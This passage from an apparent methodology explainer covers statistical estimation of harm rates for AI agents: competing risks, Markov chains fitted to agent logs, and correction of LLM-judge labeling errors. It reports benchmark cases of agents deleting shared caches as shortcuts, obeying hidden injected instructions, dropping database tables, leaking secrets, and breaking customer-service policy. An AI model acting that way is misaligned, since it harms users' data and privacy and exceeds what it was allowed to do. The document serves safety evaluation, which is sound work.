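If all the tasks were alike and the hazard fell from 5.5% to 2.3% within each one, the figure would be only 0.470², or 22.1%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper about modeling agent logs, recommends looking for this kind of gap as a quick check for hidden differences that repeated runs share.

Tasks seem to differ a lot in METR's data. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's runs on the same task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

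The 34.2% is also the probability that a single run avoids harm for 40 steps, because two 20-step runs carry the same total risk as one 40-step run when the hazard is constant within each task. Zhao extends this to Weibull hazards that rise or fall within a task. The probability that two runs of length t both succeed then equals the probability that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds. This equivalent single run is 1.4 times as long as each of the two runs for k = 2, where the hazard rises, and 3.2 times as long for k = 0.6, where it falls. An analyst can therefore estimate k by comparing the success curve for single runs with the curve for pairs.

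When Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data, none of the main analyses showed clear evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the hazard seemed to rise. The 95% interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five such models in the earlier release and for nine of the ten in the later one.

This finding is fragile. When Zhao used only the tasks whose human completion times METR had measured, leaving out those it had estimated, the finding held for three of the five models in the earlier release and none of the ten in the later one. Correlated runs could also make the hazard appear to rise when it doesn't. If several runs start together and a server problem makes them all fail, the shared failure will look like the effect of a hard task, and the method will overestimate k. When Zhao used only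 pairs of runs from different batches, the hazard still rose for all five models in the earlier release. In the later release, five models had enough data for this check, and the hazard rose for only three of them.

### Whether a longer task changes its early steps

Interpreting these estimates as hazards within a task requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there. For example, suppose an agent completes 87% of its 24-step tasks but 40% of its 48-step tasks. Without this assumption, the drop could mean that the second half of a long task is harder than the first, or that every step of a long task is harder, including the steps it shares with a short one.

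METR's data can't be used to test whether the prefix assumption holds, because each task appears at only one length. Zhao proves that if lengthening a task never raises the agent's chance of completing it, a model that satisfies the assumption will fit the final results perfectly, whether or not the assumption is true. In that case, no statistical method that uses only those results can detect a violation.

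Zhao therefore ran an experiment in which shorter and longer tasks began with the same steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model attempted 100 of these tasks eight times at each length.

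In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48, even though the calculations in those 24 steps were the same. Later experiments with the same model found drops of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. A model from a second family, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, was also less accurate in longer tasks. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps. It gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 longer runs, but counting all of those as correct would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

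In one of the Qwen experiments, making the task longer barely affected failures in the first six steps but increased them later. Among runs with no mistakes through step 18, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when another 24 steps followed.

Most of the effect on Qwen came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens, the units of text a language model reads. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists caused about half of the effect, and asking for more steps seemed to matter too. When Zhao gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to roughly the short-task level. An operator might get the same benefit by splitting a long job into shorter ones, if someone can check the result of each piece before starting the next.

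The experiments also recorded errors step by step, so Zhao could test for a rising hazard within a run without the prefix assumption. If the hazard in a task doesn't rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the chance of getting all 48 right averaged about 50 percentage points below that square, so the hazard must have risen in at least some tasks. Zhao then reanalyzed the Qwen data using only the final results, as someone with METR's data would have to. In all five comparisons, this made the hazard seem to rise more steeply than it did in the step-by-step records.

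Task length is hard to define because a task that takes a human longer isn't necessarily harder for an agent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports on 23,392 episodes in which ten models attempted tasks of four lengths, based on estimates of how long a human would need. Average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest, but the decline varied widely by type of work. An overall performance score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in the worst-affected domain, but by only 0.03 on tasks that involved extracting structured information.

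All of these studies measure errors rather than harms. Each follows a single type of event, so none treats harm and safe stops as separate outcomes. The models in Zhao's arithmetic tasks also had no tools that could do damage. An agent could make more errors in a long task without being more likely to cause harm, such as deleting a database.

Still, a lab shouldn't assume that the first 20 steps of a 40-step job have the same hazard of harm as a 20-step job. It could check by running the same tasks with and without an extension and comparing how many episodes have ended in harm by step 20. Because harms are usually much rarer than arithmetic mistakes, this would take far more runs than Zhao needed. A longer task also differs from an unchanged task with a larger step budget, because it often has longer instructions, more files to read and a different plan.

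### Hazards that depend on the agent's current state

Some differences between episodes are visible in the log. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers inserted mistakes into a model's record of its own previous answers. The more mistakes they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. For an affected model, an episode that already contains several errors has a different outlook from one that has gone smoothly, even at the same step.

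An *absorbing Markov chain* can represent such differences. It splits the single "running" state into several, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the agent's current state. Harm and success remain absorbing states.

For example, suppose an agent alternates between planning and acting, starting with planning:

| Current state | Plan next | Act next | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
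| Plan | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Act | 0.60 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Let p be the probability that harm comes first for an agent that is planning, and a the same probability for an agent that is acting. Each can be written in terms of what might happen at the next step:

p = 0.10p + 0.90a

a = 0.60p + 0.03

The equation for p simplifies to p = a. Substituting this into the equation for a gives 0.40a = 0.03, so a is 0.075. With no step limit, harm comes first in 7.5% of episodes and success in the other 92.5%.

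Counting visits gives the same answer. The episode has a 40% chance of ending each time the agent acts, so the agent acts 1 / 0.40, or 2.5, times on average. With a 3% chance of harm each time, the probability that harm comes first is 2.5 × 3%, or 7.5%. For larger chains, the analyst puts the probabilities of moving between running states into a matrix, Q. The matrix (I − Q)^(−1), where I is the identity matrix, contains the average number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's average visits by its hazard of harm and adding the results gives the probability that harm comes first.

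The chain also gives probabilities for a limited number of steps. After ten steps, about 6.7% of episodes have ended in harm, 83.2% have ended in success and 10.0% are still running.

An analyst who ignored the states would see this agent's pooled hazard of harm go from zero at step 1 to 2.7% at step 2, 0.4% at step 3 and 2.5% at step 4, then settle at about 1.6% after many more steps. The agent itself never changes. The hazard swings because nearly all the episodes are in the acting state at step 2, and most are back in planning at step 3.

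Adding states to the model could capture the effect of earlier errors. Suppose that after a failed tool call, the agent moves permanently to a second cycle of planning and acting, in which each action has a 9% chance of harm and a 31% chance of success. From then on, the probability that harm comes first is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.31), or 22.5%, three times as high as before. An operator who saw the failed call in the log could use that figure to decide whether to step in.

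*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) introduces TraceToChain, a method for building such chains from agent logs. TraceToChain describes each step by features such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the step is a retry. It groups similar steps into states, counts how often agents move from each state to the others or to an exit, and converts the counts into probabilities.

Before doing so, TraceToChain adds one to every count, so that a move missing from the logs doesn't get a probability of zero. In a chain with six running states and TraceToChain's two exits, success and failure, a state that agents visited 100 times without a failure would get an estimated failure hazard of 1/108, or 0.9% per visit. If an analyst used the failure exit for a rare harm, the estimate could come mostly from these added counts.

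TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both a timing check and a memory check. The timing check compares when successes happen in the logs with when the chain predicts they should. The memory check tests whether the previous state helps predict the next state once the current state is known. In 15 sets of artificial logs where the previous state did matter, only the memory check caught the problem, and it did so in all 15.

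The main test used 400 artificial logs for each of seven imitated agent frameworks. TraceToChain built a chain from half the logs and used it to predict the share of runs in the other half that would succeed within any given number of steps. The largest error was 5.3 percentage points, and the median of the seven frameworks' largest errors was 4.8.

These controlled tests used logs generated by Markov chains with some noise added, so they show that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists. Whether real agents behave like Markov chains remains open, and the paper leaves tests on raw logs from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks to future work. An error of five percentage points may be acceptable for a success rate, but it is nearly as large as the entire harm rate in the four-step worked example, which was 5.65%. The timing check also covers only successes, so a chain could pass it even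 if its timing of harms is wrong.

A chain gives a prediction for any number of steps, but using one fitted to short tasks to predict long ones assumes that the probabilities in each state don't change with task length. In Zhao's experiments, the same steps were harder in longer tasks, so a chain fitted to the short tasks would have overestimated performance on the long ones.

### Where the pooled estimate remains valid

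The Aalen-Johansen estimate is valid for the same mix of tasks and the same budget, even if hazards differ between tasks or depend on an episode's history. In the example with risky and mild tasks, 53.0% of episodes end in harm by step 20. The estimator recovers this figure by combining the pooled hazards from each step, although those hazards describe neither type of task. Assuming that the hazard stayed at its step 1 value of 5.5% for all 20 steps would give 67.7%.

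The Aalen-Johansen estimator can estimate how many subjects are in each state at each time without the Markov assumption that only the current state matters, even though Aalen and Johansen derived it under that assumption. Overgaard (2019), in *State occupation probabilities in non-Markov models*, credits Datta and Satten with showing this in 2001. The estimates do require censoring to be unrelated to how the episode is going.

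The reason is clearest when there is only one running state, as in the basic diagram for harm, success and safe stops. Mao (2026), in *Aalen-Johansen as an augmented IPCW estimator*, explains that the estimate then equals a weighted count, like the one that gave 5.65% in the four-step worked example. Such a count doesn't depend on any assumption about how hazards develop.

Predictions for an episode already under way are less reliable. Suppose an analyst uses the planning and acting states to predict what will happen to an agent that is planning at step 10. Mao shows that if earlier events still matter, the prediction can be wrong even as an average over all episodes that are planning at step 10. This is because the calculation for each later step uses the hazard for all episodes in a given state at that time, including those that got there by a different route. For example, the prediction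 for an agent that has just had a failed tool call would be based partly on agents that never had one.

The probability of harm also depends on the mix of tasks. If 80% of the tasks were risky instead of half, the probability of harm by step 20 would rise from 53.0% to 73.9%. If only 20% were risky, it would fall to 32.1%. A lab that knows each task's type can estimate a separate curve for each type and weight the curves to match the mix it expects in deployment. This won't help with types of task the lab has never tested.

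It won't help with longer tasks either. For those, the lab needs some runs at the new length, preferably on tasks it has also run in a shorter form, so that it can see whether the extra length changes the hazard of the early steps.

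## Deciding what counts as harm or success, and correcting wrong labels

The estimates so far are based on logs in which every episode already has a correct label. In practice, many episodes both cause harm and finish the task, some harms are discovered only weeks later, and log reviewers make mistakes.

### Runs that do harm and finish the task

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed copies of realistic software projects. Each task contains a hazard. In 289 tasks, an attacker has hidden instructions in a file or a tool's output. In 186, there is no attacker, but a risky shortcut is available. In the other 241, a comment, setting or other detail in the project implies that the obvious action is unsafe.

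In one shortcut task, the agent has to free disk space by dealing with one project's old files. It can use a slower tool that moves only those files or a faster one that deletes a cache shared by several projects. Claude Opus 4.6 used the slower tool. DeepSeek-R1 used the faster one, and its run counts as a completed task.

The researchers labeled each run according to whether it contained a safety violation and how it ended:

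| Label | Violation | How the run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful completion | Yes | The agent finished | 3,869 | 41.6% |
| Accidental harm | Yes | The agent failed | 2,043 | 21.9% |
| Late refusal | Yes | The agent stopped over a safety concern | 103 | 1.1% |
| Safe completion | No | The agent finished | 1,925 | 20.7% |
| Safe refusal | No | The agent stopped for a good reason | 206 | 2.2% |
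| Incapable | No | The agent failed, or refused when it had a safe way forward | 1,162 | 12.5% |

Agents finished the task, or claimed to, in 62% of runs, but two-thirds of those runs contained a violation. Violations would be much less common in ordinary work, where most tasks don't contain a trap.

Late refusal and accidental harm can begin with the same action. In one task, two models ran a database migration script containing disguised commands that delete two tables, so both runs count as harm first. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then worked out what had happened and stopped, which is a late refusal. Ling-flash-2.0 blamed the missing tables on an incomplete setup, ran the script again and eventually got stuck, which is accidental harm.

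*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses 110 ordinary office requests, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's departure. If the agent puts the reason for the meeting in the title of a shared calendar entry, it books the meeting and reveals a secret in the same action. Each attempt is classified as a safe completion, a deferral to the user, or unsafe. An attempt with an unsafe action counts as unsafe even if the agent later finishes the task or defers.

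Each model attempted every task five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro for 9.1%. These tasks are harder than average, because the researchers kept only those on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had repeatedly acted unsafely.

These figures don't give the probability of harm on a single attempt. GPT-6 Astra was unsafe at least once on 30 tasks, so between 30 and 150 of its 550 attempts were unsafe (5.5% to 27.3%). The ranking of the bottom two models is also uncertain. DeepSeek had at least one safe attempt on 51.8% of tasks, compared with 46.4% for Gemini. Combining these percentages with the share of tasks that had at least one unsafe attempt puts the harm rate per attempt between 58% and 72% for Gemini and between 57% and 82% for DeepSeek.

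Violations also turn up in benchmarks that weren't designed to provoke them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) studied a small open model acting as a customer service agent for an online shop in τ²-bench, a benchmark that mainly checks whether the right changes end up in a database. The model passed 239 of 456 runs, but 52 of those passes broke the shop's written policy.

Most of those 52 depended on how the researchers read one rule, which requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If an agent announces two changes and the customer says "yes" once, the second change is a violation only if each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" covers both, only about 24 of the 239 passes contain a violation. Either reading is defensible, but a lab that chooses between them after seeing the results can more than double its count or cut it by more than half.

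The share also depends on what counts as a violation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) evaluated the earlier τ-bench by a broader standard that included false statements to the customer and ignored preferences. By that standard, between 27% and 78% of successes were flawed, depending on the model and type of task. For a competing-risks analysis, a lab would have to decide which of these flaws are serious enough to count as harm. A misquoted baggage rule, for example, may not belong in the same category as an unauthorized refund.

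### Three ways to count these runs

The simplest approach is to score only the first event. A run in which the agent does harm and also completes the task then counts as harm first, provided that a task is complete only when the agent hands back control. In SABER, this gives 64.6% harm first, 20.7% success first and 14.7% neither. The probability of success first measures how often the agent finishes without having done any harm, rather than how often a customer receives finished work.

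Hu and colleagues exclude incapable runs from their main harm rate, which is a reasonable way to avoid rewarding a model for failing, but it means the rate is not the probability that harm comes first. The exclusion raises the overall figure from 64.6% to 73.8%, and it can also change comparisons between models. On their measure, DeepSeek-V3 looks considerably more dangerous than GPT-5.4, at 72.4% against 63.9%. As a share of all runs, the two are almost equal, at about 53.5% and 52.7%, because DeepSeek-V3 was incapable more often.

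A second approach gives harm with completion its own category. SABER's runs then divide into 41.6% with both harm and completion, 23.1% with harm only, 20.7% with completion only and 14.7% with neither. The first and third figures sum to the overall completion rate, and the first two sum to the overall harm rate. An operator can use these rates to weigh the value of completed work against the harm done.

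This works well for complete runs but causes problems when a log ends before the run does. If an agent deletes a file at step 3 and its log ends at step 8, the analyst knows that harm came first. But the analyst can't tell whether the episode belongs with "harm only" or "harm with completion", because that depends on what happened after step 8.

A multi-state model avoids this by adding a state for episodes that continue after harm. The deletion moves the episode from "running, no harm" to "running after harm", and from there it can finish, stop or fail. This resembles the *illness-death model* in medicine, in which a healthy person can die directly or become ill first. The Aalen-Johansen estimator then gives the probability of being in each state at each step, such as "finished after harm by step 20". The model can also show whether harm makes an agent more or less likely to finish. In SABER,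 harm was evidently not a major obstacle to finishing, since agents finished 64% of the runs in which they did harm and 58% of the others.

Because these risks are only semi-competing, one run can show both harm and completion. *Fitting a shared frailty illness-death model to left-truncated semi-competing risks data* points out that seeing both events in the same subject gives at least partial information about how they are related. Ordinary competing-risks data contain no such information. Some researchers model that relationship with copulas, but *The versatility of multi-state models for the analysis of longitudinal data* recommends multi-state models because they don't rely on latent event times.

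### Harm that appears after delivery

The multi-state diagram can also have an arrow from success to harm. If an agent delivers code that passes every test but brings down a website three weeks later, a first-event analysis would count only the success.

Suppose agents attempt 1,000 code changes. They deliver 700, cause harm first in 50, and do neither in the other 250. The team then watches the delivered changes for outages. In the first 10 days, 28 of the 700 (4%) cause one. The agents delivered 272 of the remaining 672 too recently for the team to have watched them past day 10. Of the other 400, 16 (also 4%) cause an outage between days 11 and 30.

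The estimated chance that a delivered change causes an outage within 30 days is 1 − (0.96 × 0.96), or 7.8%. Since agents deliver 70% of the changes they attempt, about 5.5% of attempts succeed and then cause an outage. Harm came first in another 5%, so the total harm rate is 10.5%, more than twice the rate from the first-event analysis.

The 7.8% is a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which is valid here because harm is the only event the team tracks after delivery. If developers often delete or rewrite delivered code within the month, deletion and rewriting become competing events, and the team needs the Aalen-Johansen estimator again.

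The analysis should use the date a harm occurred, not the date someone discovered it. Suppose an agent delivers a faulty script that overwrites a company's backups on day 3, and nobody notices until day 40. An analysis of harm within 30 days should include this case, but one based on discovery dates would miss it. Discovery dates also make a closely watched agent look worse than a neglected one. To use occurrence dates, the team has to keep looking for harms well after day 30, because some from the first 30 days will still be undiscovered then.

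The definition of harm must also specify which event counts as the harm. If harm means losing the backups, it happened on day 3, after a success. If it means writing a script that destroys backups, it happened during the episode, and the correct label is harm first.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) dates known bugs by the commits (saved sets of code changes) that introduced them, then checks whether an agent or a person wrote each commit. The paper suggests that a decline in such bugs over time could reflect more experienced reviewers and better models. Unequal follow-up might also contribute, since bugs in recent code have had less time to surface.

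Sometimes researchers know only roughly when an event occurred. *Additive-multiplicative hazards regression models for interval-censored semi-competing risks data* deals with dementia, which doctors may detect only at periodic visits, so they know only that it began between two visits. A patient who dies before the next visit may never receive a diagnosis. Similarly, a team that audits its AI systems once a week knows only the week in which a harm occurred, and it may miss the harm altogether if someone shuts the system down before the next audit.

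Studies give inconsistent evidence about later fixes, which teams may be tempted to use as a substitute for harms because version histories record them automatically. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which a fix followed 3.68% of agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) within 30 days, a higher rate than for people's. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), one study found that later changes to agents' code were more often corrections than adaptations, unlike changes to human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes another in which developers mostly changed AI-generated files to extend features and human-written files to fix bugs. The studies it reviews also track different units of code, from single lines to whole files.

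Checking code at delivery can reveal some defects before they do damage. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated code checker before and after 1,210 accepted bug fixes written by agents. It found new problems, including some severe bugs, and concluded that acceptance is not a reliable sign of quality. Most of the apparent differences between agents disappeared after adjustment for the size of the change. A warning from a code checker is not itself a harm, so a team would still need to learn how often such defects cause one.

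### How a judge's errors change the harm rate

Reading thousands of logs by hand takes a lot of work, so many evaluations use a language model as a judge. SABER combines a judge with fixed rules that flag dangerous commands and changes. The rules flagged 4,198 of the 6,015 harmful runs, and the judge identified the other 1,817.

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful episodes that it labels harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless episodes that it labels harmless. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity labels 10,000 episodes, of which 100, or 1%, are harmful. It correctly flags 90 harmful episodes and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The recorded harm rate is therefore 189 out of 10,000, or 1.89%, almost twice the true rate.

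In general,

recorded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this judge, the corrected rate is (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 / 0.89, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges and provides confidence intervals.

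The same judge can overstate or understate the harm rate, depending on the true rate. In this example, the recorded rate is too high when the true rate is below 9.1%, because false alarms outnumber missed harms, and too low when the true rate is above 9.1%. The errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. If a new agent halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the recorded rate falls by only 24%, from 1.89% to 1.45%.

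When harm is rare, the correction depends mostly on specificity. The table applies it to the same recorded rate of 1.89%, using different assumptions about the judge:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1.00% |
| 80% | 99% | 1.13% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 1.55% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 0.44% |
| 90% | 98.1% | −0.01% |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity barely changes the corrected rate, while an error of half a point in specificity changes it by about half. The negative rate in the last row suggests that the assumed specificity is wrong or that the sample is too small. On one dataset, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction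 is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 100%, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity must both be measured on the unit it labels, whether that is a step or a whole episode. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps will flag 4.9% of harmless 50-step episodes, so its specificity is 99.9% per step but 95.1% per episode. Specificity per episode falls further as episodes get longer.

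### Correcting the cumulative incidence

Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos (2015), in *Impact of and Correction for Outcome Misclassification in Cumulative Incidence Estimation*, extend the correction to whole curves. Let F₁ be the true cumulative incidence of harm and F₂ that of the other endings combined. If the judge mistakes a share a of harms for other endings, and a share b of other endings for harms, the recorded curve for harm is

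(1 − a) × F₁(t) + b × F₂(t)

If the judge sometimes misses harms but never raises a false alarm, the estimated harm curve is too low by the same proportion at every step. If it raises false alarms but misses no harms, the curve is too high, by an amount that grows with the number of episodes that end in other ways. When both errors occur, the bias can go either way and can change as episodes proceed.

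In the four-step worked example, harm came first in 1.0% of episodes by step 1 and 5.65% by step 4, while 24% and 80.85% had ended in other ways. If 10% of harms are labeled as something else (a) and 1% of other endings are labeled as harm (b), the recorded figures for harm are 1.14% at step 1, which is 14% too high, and 5.89% at step 4, which is 4% too high.

The corrected estimate is

F₁(t) = [(1 − b) × recorded harm(t) − b × recorded other endings(t)] / (1 − a − b)

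At step 4, this is (0.99 × 5.89 − 0.01 × 80.61) / 0.89, or 5.65%. The corrected curve can dip, which a cumulative probability can't do, so Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos replace each value with the highest one reached so far. They prove that this estimator is uniformly consistent, meaning its largest error anywhere on the curve shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. The proof requires that a and b are known and add up to less than 1. In their simulations, the uncorrected curves had an average bias of up to 38%, compared with about 1% or less for the corrected curves.

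They also apply the method to an HIV program in sub-Saharan Africa, where many patients who seemed to have dropped out had died. Outreach workers traced a sample of 621 missing patients, and the results implied that the program had recorded about 70% of deaths as dropouts. For patients with the weakest immune systems, the correction raised estimated one-year mortality from 2.95% to 9.83%.

Another of their examples looks more like an evaluation of AI agents, with one rare outcome and one common one. According to death certificates, 9% of cancer patients over 85 had died of cancer within ten years of diagnosis, and 74% had died of other causes. If 5% of the deaths in each group are mislabeled, the true figure for cancer is 5.4%. If doctors instead mistake 10% of the other deaths for cancer, the true figure is 0.8%.

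If the true error rates are unknown, an analyst can still rule out some values. False alarms can't outnumber the recorded harms, so b must be smaller than the recorded share of harms among episodes that have ended. In the four-step example, that limit is about 6.8%.

The method corrects errors in how an episode ended but assumes that the recorded time is right. This suits death certificates, because a death attributed to the wrong cause still happened on the recorded day. But an agent can cause harm partway through a run. If the judge misses a deletion at step 3 and the agent finishes at step 10, the episode is recorded as a success at step 10 and wrongly counted as running and harmless from step 3 until then. The method also assumes that a and b stay constant and that the judge never mistakes a finished episode for an unfinished one. Where these assumptions are doubtful, it is safer to correct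 only the total at the end of the step budget, using error rates for whole episodes of that length.

Correcting the labels for harm, success and neither together requires a table of error rates with an entry for each pair of true and recorded outcomes. Lee and colleagues' method extends to this case by treating the table as a matrix and inverting it. The validation sample must then include enough episodes with each of the three true outcomes.

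### What a validation sample must contain

To estimate a judge's error rates, people must label some of the same episodes. For BARC-Bench, Li and colleagues had three reviewers assess 300 attempts by two of the models. The judge agreed with the majority of reviewers on 90% of the attempts. The paper doesn't report how many of the 30 disagreements were missed harms and how many were false alarms.

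The difference could be enormous. Suppose the majority considered 60 of the 300 attempts unsafe:

| The 30 disagreements | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recorded rate if true harm is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missed harms | 50% | 100% | 0.5% |
| All false alarms | 100% | 87.5% | 13.4% |

Both judges agree with the majority 90% of the time. Agreement means even less when harm is rare. If 1% of episodes were harmful, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect reviewer on the other 99%.

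The BARC-Bench reviewers also saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which may have drawn them toward agreement. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had the same problem and tested for it, but had too few labels to rule out a substantial effect. After the check, Li and colleagues used the disagreements among reviewers to improve the judge, so the 90% figure applies to an earlier version. The people who label a validation sample should not see the judge's answers first, and the judge should not be changed afterward.

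Some studies check only the episodes the judge flagged. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 flawed successes their judge found in one part of τ-bench and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This figure is the judge's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct. It doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common harm is. The judge in the 10,000-episode example has a specificity of 99%, but fewer than half of its alarms are correct.

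SABER's check of its labels has a related weakness. Auditors agreed with 350 of 360 labels from runs that involved the judge, and Hu and colleagues extrapolate to 99.45% agreement over all 9,308 runs. Their calculation assumes that errors occur only in the 1,817 runs that the judge found harmful. But the judge also had to clear the 3,293 runs with no violation, and the paper's examples of disagreement include two runs labeled as safe completions that an auditor considered harmful.

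A sample therefore needs both episodes the judge flagged and episodes it cleared, and the analyst must weight each group by its real size. Suppose the lab in the 10,000-episode example checks 100 of the 189 flagged episodes and 100 of the 9,811 cleared ones. It would typically find that 52 of the flagged episodes and all 100 of the cleared ones are harmless. The unweighted specificity is 100 out of 152, or 66%, and weighting corrects it to 99%. Sensitivity is still hard to estimate, because the ten missed harms are scattered among the 9,811 cleared episodes and a check of 100 will probably find none.

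The lab could add episodes in which it knows harm occurred, such as ones it staged. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the validation sample has a different share of harmful episodes from the test data, as long as the judge is equally accurate on both, so staged harms would have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Harmless episodes matter even more for the precision of the estimate. With 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful episodes in the validation sample, the corrected rate of 1% would have a standard error of about 0.38 percentage points, and over 80% of the variance would come from uncertainty about specificity, which is estimated from the harmless episodes.

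The judge may be more accurate on some agents than on others, so the sample should include each agent the lab wants to compare. Yu and colleagues ran their customer service model with and without a "gate", a program that blocks tool calls that break the policy. They measured violations with a separate set of written rules, and an audit later found that these rules missed two kinds of violation. Adding rules for those two kinds raised the measured violation rate from 27.7% to 30.8% of database changes without the gate, and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it. Without the gate, the original rules had caught about 90% of the violations that the repaired rules found, but with the gate they had caught fewer than half. The gate had blocked most of the violations that the original rules could detect, but had let through many that they couldn't.

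Sometimes the lab would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. For the same number of human labels, a simple count of those labels had a lower variance than a corrected estimate from any of the judges. In the 1% example, if people label a random sample of episodes, using their labels to correct the judge gives a standard error about 17% larger than counting the harms they found.

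*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, a method that combines human and judge labels. It starts with the harm rate in the human-labeled sample, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of episodes overall than in that sample. In the 1% example, with very many judged episodes, the standard error would be about 24% smaller than with human labels alone. The human-labeled episodes must be a random sample from the agent under test, so the lab can't reuse them for its next agent.

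## Live deployments: interruptions, monitors and rare harms

In most evaluations, an agent runs until it finishes, gives up or uses its last step. In live use, someone may be watching and able to stop it at any moment. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions, comes closer to live use than most, because a simulated user answers the agent and corrects it between turns. But the simulated user can't interrupt the agent while it is working, so the test may record a harm at step 7 that a real user would have prevented by stopping the agent at step 6.

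Live use can also be more dangerous than a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work for long periods behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations had not captured those failures, and it suspended access until it had improved the model and its safeguards.

### How often people interrupt

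Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It counts interruptions by turn, which is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

The experienced users let Claude run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, so they weren't necessarily more cautious. Anthropic suggests that people who approve every action in advance seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when something goes wrong.

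Claude inferred the users' reasons from a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
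| To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, although no category is labeled "about to do harm". When a user stops the agent because it has misunderstood which server to clean up, the interruption violates the requirement that censoring be unrelated to what would have happened next. The table suggests that such interruptions are common.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. 12% of these pauses were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

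*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order in almost 18,000 sessions collected from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, while Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3%. The researchers call the second figure surprisingly low compared with Anthropic's. The difference could come from the users, the period or the way each study identified a question. Until someone explains it, a team would be unwise to use either study's rates for its own deployment.

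A task can also span several turns. After an interruption, the user often types a correction and the work continues. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns. If each turn had an independent 9% chance of interruption, 31% of four-turn sessions would contain at least one. An analyst who treats each session as an episode therefore needs a "waiting for the user" state that leads back to "running". If each turn is an episode, as in the examples below, an interruption ends it.

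### Records that can't be linked

Anthropic also studied 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which customers run their own agents. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. But the company has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions, so it analyzed each call in isolation.

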